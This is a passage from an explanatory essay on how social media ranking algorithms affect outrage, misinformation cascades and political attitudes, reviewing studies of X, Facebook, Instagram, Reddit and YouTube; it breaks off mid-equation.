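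They compared the results using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. People's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values that X amplified. So people mostly followed accounts that shared their values, but X tended to select posts that didn't. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

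These correlations are modest, and they describe how X selects from the available posts. Those posts already matched users' values fairly well, so a feed could still be agreeable overall.

People's reactions to posts differed by type:

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

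Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that users engage more with content they disagree with. The table supports this only for replies, since people liked and reposted content that matched their values.

Replies were 6.8% of the reactions, but Twitter's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other reaction had counted as one like, replies would have made up about two-thirds of the total score. If a woman likes fifteen posts about conservation and then writes one furious reply to an oil lobbyist, her feed could fill with lobbyists. If she argues with them too, the system gets more evidence that she responds to lobbyists. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a system that planned ahead learned to show people the other side, but a short-sighted system could do the same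 here because a reply counts for so much.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The data on individual reactions cover 961 events from 149 people, which suggests only about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues call for a larger experiment to test the mechanism. There is also another possible explanation. X mostly amplified posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about caring and nature. If it did this for everyone, Democrats' feeds would clash more with their values even if X had learned nothing from their arguments.

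Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, backed the first explanation. Responding to the study, he said that the model predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait," and that the company had known angry replies led people to see more of it. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said that X had since multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. That would be a very large effect for one changed weight, but the figure is Bier's own.

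### Whether ranking only gives people what they want

Defenders of engagement ranking can argue that it reflects demand. On this view, people are drawn to arguments, and a company that shows them arguments is only serving its customers. Economists have good reasons to trust what people do over what they say, since people can easily tell a survey that they prefer documentaries without watching any. Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one.

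The surveys in Milli and colleagues' study partly support this view. Participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary). But they rated the political tweets that Twitter had selected 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Ranking may therefore serve people reasonably well on subjects such as football or baking, but not on politics.

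The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had judged. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. It had about as much hostility toward the other side as Twitter's feed. This makes it less likely that participants were simply giving virtuous answers, since people trying to look virtuous would probably have rejected that hostility too.

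Clicks also measure some wants better than others. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually want with ones based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, but they felt better off with the second kind and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. If that holds for social media, a company that follows clicks may be giving up some of the long-term loyalty that engagement was meant to measure.

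The objection is right that ranking responds to how people really behave. But a person who replies furiously to a post isn't asking for more like it, and engineers choose how much that reply counts in the ranking.

The feed that Milli and colleagues built from what users said they wanted to see was closer to a filter bubble than Twitter's was, because people tended to leave out the other side. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds based on users' values could also create "value echo chambers," though he suspects many people do value variety. The pool of 20 tweets in Milli's study may have made the problem look worse. Twitter's ranking had picked about half of them, so participants had few civil tweets from the other side to choose from.

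Milli and colleagues also made a small change to how they broke ties. People could answer only "yes," "indifferent" or "no" about each tweet, so many tweets tied, and the researchers had first ordered these at random. When they instead ranked the tied tweets without hostility higher, the feed became much less hostile and no longer showed people more from their own side than the other feeds did. The company might not lose much by doing something similar, because in a Twitter experiment the researchers cite, moving hostile posts down the feed did not reduce how often people liked or shared posts.

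## How misinformation spreads and what ranking adds

Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation and toxicity were unusually common among reshared posts. The ranking may have favored false posts, people may have been more eager to share them, or both. To tell these explanations apart, we need a definition of misinformation and a model of how sharing works.

Misinformation is false or misleading claims, whether or not the person spreading them knows it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads knowing it is false. If a propagandist invents a story about poisoned tap water and a father who believes it repeats it word for word, only the propagandist is spreading disinformation.

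A neighbor who shares the story because it is exciting, without wondering whether it is true, is harder to classify. She is careless, but she doesn't know the story is false, so she isn't spreading disinformation either. She may be quite typical, since *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) argues that people pass on information mainly for the social reasons that motivate gossip.

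Misinformation is harder to separate from news that is true but misleading. Suppose a newspaper accurately reports that a nurse died the week after a vaccination. When millions of people get a vaccine, some will die the following week by coincidence. If the article explains this but the headline doesn't, the story misleads people who see only the headline in their feeds, but not those who read on. A fact-checker would find no false sentence in it. *Misunderstanding Misinformation*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the obsession with the accuracy of individual posts misguided, and recommends studying narratives and people's reasons for sharing them. But narratives are hard to count, so most researchers measure something narrower, such as claims that fact-checkers have rated false or links to websites with a poor record.

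### Cascades as branching processes

Suppose each person who shares a post causes R further shares on average. One original post leads to R shares, those lead to R² more, and so on. The expected total, including the original, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), if R is below 1

If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a cascade that takes off stops only when it runs short of new people to reach. Mathematicians call this model a branching process and first used it to study how family surnames die out.

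R is the number of people who see each share multiplied by the chance that each of them reshares it. If 80 people see each share and 1% of them reshare it, R is 0.8 and the expected total is 5 shares. If a ranking places the post slightly higher, so that 90 people see each share, R is 0.9 and the expected total is 10. A 12.5% increase in the number of people who see each share therefore doubles the expected size of the cascade, and nobody could detect the doubling by looking at one person's feed.

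The closer R is to 1, the more a small boost matters:

| R | Expected total | Increase in the total if R rises by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 23% |

By contrast, doubling the number of original false posts, as cheap AI-written text might, would only double the total.

Researchers have estimated R from real cascades by dividing the number of shares in each generation by the number in the generation before. *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 0.46 for tweets about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 0.90 for tweets from October 2010 that contained links. The 0.90 may be too high, because the sample favored links that had spread widely. *Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes* (Luo, Hu and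 Sun, 2026) reports averages between 0.57 and 0.75 on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, for posts about a talent show, a film and a killing in self-defense. These figures show that real cascades can be in the range where small boosts matter, though none of them is specific to misinformation.

### Where the model fails

The original post usually gets far more shares than any later one, often because its author has more followers. If it gets S direct shares on average, the expected total becomes 1 + S/(1 − R). A politician's post with 1,000 direct shares and an R of 0.5 has an expected total of 2,001, without any long chains. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón et al., 2024) distinguishes such wide bursts of sharing from deep chains that pass from person to person. A ranking can enlarge a burst by showing the original post to more people.

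The formula also treats each post in isolation. Gleeson and colleagues found that a model with limited attention fits the Twitter data better. In that model, someone who follows 400 accounts is about half as likely to retweet a given tweet as someone who follows 200. Posts compete for attention, so a ranking that raises R for one post lowers it for the posts it displaces. Ranking can change which posts spread, but it can't double the spread of every post.

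Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. Suppose R is 0.9 for everyone and the number of shares each person causes varies only by chance, following a Poisson distribution. This is the usual pattern when many people each have a small, independent chance of acting. Then 41% of posts get no shares, and more than half of cascades contain at most two posts. The average is still ten posts because a few cascades are much larger.

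In reality, R also changes as a cascade grows. Luo and colleagues point out that some users are far more influential than others and that people tire of a story as it ages. On a platform like TikTok, a video can reach a million strangers without anyone resharing it, so the model describes only a small part of what happens there.

### True and false stories on Twitter

In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) made the best-known comparison of how true and false stories spread. They searched Twitter for replies that linked to any of six fact-checking websites, traced each reply to the tweet it answered, and collected that tweet's retweets. This gave them about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people.

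True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. No true story went more than ten retweets deep, but some false ones went to 19. The gap between true and false stories was largest for politics.

The people who spread false stories had fewer followers, tweeted less and had joined Twitter more recently than those who spread true ones, so their accounts don't explain the gap. Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that falsehoods were 70% more likely than true stories to be retweeted, after controlling for such differences in the original tweeter's account. Removing automated accounts from the data did not change the main results.

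They suspected that novelty was part of the reason. They compared the topics of the rumors that about 5,000 users had retweeted with the topics of a sample of tweets each user could have seen in the 60 days before. The false rumors differed more from those tweets than the true ones did. Replies to false rumors also expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. The researchers don't claim that novelty caused the retweets.

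The study compared doubtful claims that turned out to be true with doubtful claims that turned out to be false, rather than ordinary news with false news, because fact-checkers rarely investigate a story unless someone doubts it. To check for bias in what fact-checkers choose, the researchers had three students investigate 13,240 other cascades, and the results were nearly identical. But a rumor-detection program had found those cascades, so they were also rumors. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumors on Facebook found that true rumors were shared more than false ones and that their cascades differed little in depth. Vosoughi and colleagues consider that study less conclusive because it was smaller and ended before false news became more common.

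Most of the study period came before Twitter began ranking its feed in 2016. Unless the gap appeared only in the last two years of that period, people can produce it without a ranking algorithm.

### Comparing cascades of the same size

Vosoughi and colleagues described false news as spreading "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly" than the truth. These may not be four separate findings, because a cascade that reaches more people has to be deeper, broader or both. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) compared true and false cascades of equal size from the same data, and the differences in shape and speed almost disappeared. According to Stanford News (2021), if a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart by the pattern of their spread.

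The branching model helps explain why. If shares follow a Poisson distribution, the probability of a cascade with n posts and a particular shape is:

probability = e^(−Rn) × R^(n−1) × (a factor that depends only on the shape)

Among cascades of the same size, the parts of the formula that contain R are identical, so R does not affect which shapes are common. A false story with an R of 0.9 would produce a cascade of exactly 100 posts about five times as often as a true story with an R of 0.8, but their cascades of that size would have the same mix of shapes.

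The method can find structural differences, since videos, images, news and petitions still spread in different patterns after Juul and Ugander matched them by size. But they conclude that true and false news differ mainly in basic "infectiousness," which corresponds to R in the model.

It is still true that false rumors on Twitter formed larger cascades and that people were more likely to retweet them, which is the most important part of the original result. The findings about novelty and emotion don't depend on the shape of cascades either. But false rumors did not spread in a different pattern from true ones of the same size. If a platform put a warning on every story that had passed through a long chain of people, it would therefore flag popular true stories just as often as equally popular false ones.

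Making people less willing to share a false post is more promising. On X, users can write community notes, which add context to misleading posts. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* reports that average engagement fell substantially after a note appeared. A Facebook experiment, discussed in the next section, went further and blocked the chain of resharing by removing reshared posts from people's feeds.

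### Who sees misinformation

Large cascades don't mean that most people see much misinformation. Around the 2016 American election, as Grinberg and colleagues reported in 2019, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review in the journal Nature, found the same pattern in other research:

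| Content | Heaviest users | Their share of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Russian influence accounts on Twitter, 2016 | 1% of users | 70% |
| Vaccine-skeptical content, 2016–2019 | Under 1% of Americans | 85% |
| Extremist YouTube channels, late 2020 | 6.3% of users | 79.8% |

When exposure is this uneven, the average overstates what most people see. If 1,000 people see a total of 10,000 dubious links, the average is ten each, but if ten of those people see 8,000 of the links, the other 990 see only about two each.

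Budak and colleagues also object to citing large numbers without a total for comparison. Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but their posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in the news feed. Untrustworthy websites received between 0.1% and 4.4% of web traffic in the United States, Britain, France and Germany from 2017 to 2021. Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

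Studies that count shares can add to this impression, since what people share differs from what they read. In one American study the review cites, "fake news" sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times on Facebook, but only 2.5% of clicks in representative data. Vosoughi and colleagues studied retweets, so their results can't show how much false news the average user saw.

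Most of these estimates classify whole websites rather than individual claims. They overstate exposure by counting true stories on untrustworthy sites, and understate it by missing the false stories that reliable sites sometimes publish.

### Whether rankings favor unreliable sources

As with angry posts, how much ranking adds depends on the baseline. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (Corsi, 2023) examined about 2.7 million tweets on Covid-19 and climate change from two weeks in January 2023. Tweets linking to low-credibility websites got more impressions (times a tweet appeared on a screen) than other tweets with similar engagement from accounts with similar follower counts. The advantage was greater for toxic tweets and for low-credibility tweets from verified accounts.

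This suggests that Twitter may have favored these tweets. But more impressions for the same number of likes and retweets also means fewer reactions per impression, so the people who saw the tweets may have been less likely to respond.

A chronological feed is a cleaner baseline, and a large 2020 experiment that used one gave the opposite result on two other platforms, Facebook and Instagram. The ranked feed showed people less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed did, according to Budak and colleagues. But Facebook had begun to undo its 2018 changes by then, so the result may not hold for the earlier ranking.

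More recently, Li and Gao's *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) examined 40 million tweets about the 2024 American election. Despite the paper's title, tweets linking to low-credibility websites averaged a third as many impressions as tweets linking to mainstream news. This is consistent with Corsi's result, because Corsi compared accounts of similar size and mainstream outlets probably have far more followers.

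Li and Gao then compared tweets with the same total engagement. Low-credibility tweets got more retweets than tweets linking to mainstream news, but replies made up a smaller share of their combined replies, retweets and quotes (33%, against 46%). Because X's score is a sum, enough likes and retweets can make up for a lack of replies. Li and Gao think this gives low-credibility tweets more exposure than they would get if the system required "thoughtful" responses (replies and quotes).

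To test this, they built a simulation of X's 2023 ranking and multiplied each tweet's usual score by a gate:

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − θ)/c))

Here, s is the weighted sum of predicted replies and quotes, θ is a threshold and c sets how gradually the gate opens. A tweet exactly at the threshold keeps half its score, and one far below it keeps almost nothing. With a strict threshold, low-credibility tweets lost about 8% of their share of exposure, equivalent to a fall from 25% to 23%. Of the 2,083 weight combinations tested, about three-quarters shifted exposure toward low-credibility tweets. Cutting the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5, as X did in 2026, made no significant difference in the simulation.

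The modest effect is plausible, but it is hard to call replies thoughtful when there are signs that ranking posts by predicted replies promoted ragebait on X. A feed that required replies might show people slightly fewer unreliable links but considerably more arguments. Li and Gao tested only the effect on unreliable links, and they used simulated users.

### Whether the harm is overstated

Budak and colleagues conclude in their review that public debate exaggerates both exposure to misinformation and the role of algorithms, and neglects people's demand for such content. Only 0.4% of YouTube's algorithmic recommendations led users to extremist channels. Many of those channels' viewers had subscribed or followed links from other sites. David Rothschild, who co-wrote the review, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people very rarely go to YouTube for baking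 videos and end up at Nazi websites. When Parler, a social network popular with the far right, went offline in 2021, its users' overall consumption of fringe content did not measurably fall, because they went elsewhere for it.

Other researchers disagree. Scientific American quotes another commentary in Nature that considers online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. In a critical reply to the review, Berger (2024) stresses that the review refutes "three very specific claims." A small audience can do serious harm even when average exposure is low, as when a believer in the Pizzagate conspiracy theory carried a rifle into a restaurant.

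The cascade model gives another reason not to rely on averages. Suppose a false post has an R of 0.5 among ordinary users and 0.95 within a committed group whose members mostly share with one another. Starting in the group instead of among ordinary users raises its expected total from 2 to 20. Budak and colleagues believe that algorithms mostly offer extreme content to people who have sought it out. That spares everyone else and would hardly change the average feed, but it delivers the content to the people most likely to pass it on.

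The review accepts much of this. It calls for platforms to measure exposure among the heaviest consumers, where it says the risk of real harm is greatest. It also says that politicians and the mainstream press often spread falsehoods to far larger audiences than those falsehoods reach directly online.

Misleading stories in reputable outlets could matter even more because they reach more people. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 people see an invented story about a vaccine on a dubious website, and it puts one in 50 of them, or 200 people, off the vaccine. If 5 million people see the headline about the nurse and it puts off only one in 1,000, that is 5,000 people. A study that classifies websites by reliability would count the first story as misinformation and the second as trustworthy news. We therefore can't work out how much harm misleading information does just from how much people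 are exposed to dubious websites.

Most of the evidence on both sides comes from the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect more false content in people's feeds elsewhere, partly because platforms make less effort there. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding, labeling and removing false or misleading content went to countries other than the United States. *Misinformed about misinformation* reports that platforms are ending their data sharing with outsiders, particularly in the Global South, so researchers may struggle to find out how much difference the lower effort makes.

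## What experiments on feeds show about political attitudes

Ranking affects how much anger and how many unreliable links people see, but it doesn't necessarily change their politics. To test whether it does, researchers have changed the feeds of randomly chosen users and surveyed them afterward. The main experiments all took place in the United States.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several experiments with outside academics. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the analysis, and Meta had agreed that it could not block publication.

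*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they also saw less incivility and more content from moderate friends. The chronological feed had no detectable effect on their political knowledge, views on issues or feelings about the two parties.

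In a second experiment, the team removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Reshares had brought people a good deal of political news, but removing them had no detectable effect on people's beliefs or opinions. Guess discussed this result in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

The third tested the usual remedy for echo chambers. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured what American adults saw on Facebook. The median user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from politically opposed ones. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources.

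The researchers then recruited 23,377 users. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, Facebook moved all posts from like-minded sources, including nonpolitical posts, lower in the feeds of about half of these users.

| Share of posts seen | Usual feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources that are neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
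| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| From repeat sources of misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed significantly. These included affective polarization, how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims about the election. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight. For affective polarization, they calculated that the sample was large enough to detect a change as small as 0.019 standard deviations. They also tested 272 effects on subgroups, such as strong partisans, and none was significant.

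One likely reason is that politics made up so little of the feed. Participants with the usual feed saw an average of 267 posts a day, but only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw was political. At that rate, the change would have removed only three or four like-minded political posts a day. Participants also still had television, friends and the rest of the internet, and they partly offset the change by becoming more likely to react to the like-minded posts they did see.

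Nyhan and colleagues note two limits of their experiment. For ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content, and increasing it might have a larger effect than reducing it. Many participants had also used Facebook for years, so any effect of those years was already present in both groups.

### The emergency measures

Facebook departed from its ordinary ranking for part of this period. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the news feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which altered the ranked feed they were comparing with the chronological one.

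In a separate set of Meta data on how often users saw links to news articles, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% starting on November 3, 2020. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues think the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of that difference.

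If the emergency measures caused the entire 24% drop, and it lasted from November 3 to the end of the experiment (51 of its 91 days), then without them the ranked feed would still have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. This estimate is rough, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and a surge in false election claims could have distorted the measured drop. Still, it suggests that the ranking reduced such content, but by less than the published figure.

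The consequences for attitudes are harder to work out. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed milder than usual, the experiment could have missed a benefit of switching to the chronological feed, because it compared that feed with a better ranked feed than Facebook normally offered. The experiment on like-minded sources is less likely to have this problem, because both of its groups had ranked feeds and the measures presumably applied to both.

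Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Two other members of the team later defended the collaboration as a whole in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2025). They strongly rejected the claim that the project gave the company control over how the researchers coded their variables. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, and that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate.

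The complaint about the emergency measures applies even though the academics controlled the analysis and had registered their plans in advance, because Meta could change the ranking at any time without telling anyone. The public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

The experiments are also becoming dated. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger observes that nobody can replicate them because Facebook and Instagram have already changed so much. Instagram, for example, adopted a heavily algorithmic feed only after the experiments, under pressure from TikTok.

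### Turning the algorithm on

The Facebook and Instagram experiment took the ranked feed away from people who were used to it. It didn't test what happens when people who have avoided the ranked feed start using it. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so researchers could test this without the company's cooperation by paying people to stick to one or the other.

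*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, reports such an experiment, which 4,965 American users completed over about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. At the start, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, so some people in each group switched feeds and others kept the one they had.

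| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities that match Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavorable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

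People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved right on each of the three political questions, while those who switched away from it did not move significantly on any. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, turning the algorithm on shifted the index by 0.12 standard deviations. A shift that large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand.

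Affective polarization and party loyalty didn't change in either direction, but the shift in opinions could still have widened the gap between the parties' positions. Republicans and independents appeared to account for most of the shift, while Democrats hardly moved. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

### Why turning it off did nothing

Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference through the accounts people follow. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that participants would see in each feed. The algorithmic feed had 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations than the chronological feed. Among political posts, it somewhat favored conservative ones.

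Suppose a woman switches from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one, which shows her a conservative activist she has never heard of, and she follows him. If she switches back, she will still see his posts. A man who has used the algorithmic feed for years has probably followed several such accounts already. Turning the algorithm off doesn't remove them, so he keeps seeing much of the content that persuades him.

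The data fit this account. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Posts by conservative accounts would have been 60% more common in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. The table is also consistent with this account, since on all three political questions the people who switched to the algorithm ended up close to those who had been using it all along.

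It would also help explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on Facebook and Instagram, where participants had likewise built up their networks under a ranking algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues add that leaving Facebook altogether, which also cuts people off from the accounts they follow there, has had some political effects in experiments. It reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment. In another, in 2020, it seemed to reduce support for Trump, though the result missed the threshold set in advance.

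But the evidence for the explanation is weaker than one would expect from a study of 4,965 people. Only the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed provide evidence about the effect of turning the algorithm on. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for just 556 of them, and the increase in the number following a conservative account was about ten people. Nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again, so its lasting effect is inferred from people who were already using it.

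The two groups may also differ in ways that affect the result. The algorithmic feed is the default, so people with a chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older and more educated than the others, and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who like to control what they see may also react differently to a feed that somebody else controls.

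The direction of the shift is probably specific to X. An algorithm that promoted liberal activists might have moved people to the left, and one that promoted both sides equally might have moved the average very little.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

The experiments so far changed whole feeds, which mix many kinds of posts. If only some of those posts affect people, an experiment that changes only those should be more likely to detect an effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested this on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024.

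The researchers built a browser extension that sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked every political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy. These included contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other side. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. Before the treatment began, these posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

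After three days of ordinary use, the extension changed treated participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, cutting exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the reader's politics, increasing exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group.

On the feeling thermometer, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did. When answering short questions placed in the feed, participants also reported less anger and sadness if they saw fewer hostile posts, and more if they saw more. These effects on mood no longer appeared in the survey after the experiment.

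Neither change significantly affected how often people visited X, liked posts or reposted them. About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Oddly, adding 23% had as large an effect as removing 91%. Chance could explain this, and so could the difference between the posts, since all the added ones agreed with the reader's side. The researchers took their last measurement the day after the treatment ended, so they can't tell how long the effect lasts.

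Hostile posts can change how people who identify with a party and see some political content feel about the other side, but nobody has yet shown that X's own ranking does. Gauthier and colleagues tested the ordinary ranking for seven weeks and found no change in affective polarization. Two other findings might suggest an effect: Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking amplified hostile political tweets by about 21%, and Piccardi and colleagues found that 23% more hostility cooled people toward the other party by over two degrees. The samples may partly explain the difference. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people who identified with a party and whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened.

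### Five new rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment to test whether a better ranking could do some good. They chose three algorithms in a competition among researchers and added two of their own. They gave these to randomly chosen users of Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, again through a browser extension. The 9,386 participants included a control group that kept the platforms' usual rankings.

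| Algorithm | What it did | Change in polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the two parties | Not significant |
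| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |

Affective polarization fell by an average of about 0.03 standard deviations across the five. The gap between people's thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party fell by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with an average rise of 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over four decades, so the change would undo about two and a half years of that rise.

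They also point out that the effect is similar to the one Piccardi and colleagues found. But Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth toward the other party, while Stray's experiment measured the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties. That gap narrowed partly because people cooled toward their own party, so their feelings toward the other party must have improved by less than 1.5 degrees.

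All five algorithms moved polarization in the same direction, which the researchers take as a sign that many different approaches might work. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they compared all five with the same control group. If that group became slightly more polarized by chance, all five algorithms would look better by comparison. The average effect was also barely statistically significant, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

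With the alternative rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The team doesn't know why. The increase on X matters because companies often say they can't afford a ranking that people use less, and on X the alternatives didn't reduce use. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow.

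The experiment had no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for violence. Knowledge of the news did not improve, even with Add News, which the researchers included for that purpose. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

The studies of Facebook in 2020 had samples large enough to detect an effect of this size on affective polarization, so sample size probably doesn't explain why they found none. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the results differed because the two projects tested different things. Nyhan and colleagues showed people more content from the other side, regardless of what it said, while Stray and colleagues selected posts likely to reduce hostility. A Democrat who sees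 more Republican posts may see more Republicans sneering at Democrats, which is unlikely to make her like Republicans more.

### YouTube

Most of the worry about YouTube has been that its recommendations lead people step by step to extreme videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied this with automated accounts, or bots, in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). Gauthier and colleagues count the paper among the studies that found little evidence of filter bubbles on YouTube and Google. With bots, researchers can control exactly what each account watches and see what YouTube recommends. But because bots have no opinions, researchers can't use them to measure how the recommendations affect people's politics.

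*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that recommendations designed to create a filter bubble did little to polarize the people who saw them. Stray and colleagues class this with laboratory studies on simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to ordinary use. The exposure was also brief, and watching a few slanted videos for a study is very different from choosing to watch them every evening for two years.

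### What these experiments leave out

Even a perfect version of any of these experiments would miss most of an emergent effect, because such an effect reaches treated and untreated users alike. In the experiment on like-minded sources, about 11,700 people had the changed feed, out of 231 million Americans who used Facebook every month, or roughly one user in 20,000. A treated user's friends kept their old feeds and went on posting what those feeds encouraged. Politicians also kept writing for the old ranking, because nearly all their readers still had it. In the experiment on reshares, people outside the study could still pass a rumor along, so the cascade would have been almost exactly as large as before.

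A simple model shows what gets lost. Suppose a platform plans a new ranking, and we want to know how it would change the thermometer gap, in degrees. Let b be the change in a person's gap when only her own feed changes. Let s be the further change that comes from authors writing differently, because the new ranking rewards different posts. And let m be how much her gap changes for every degree by which everyone else's gap changes, since people's feelings affect what they post. If the whole platform adopts the ranking, the average change x must satisfy x = b + s + mx, so:

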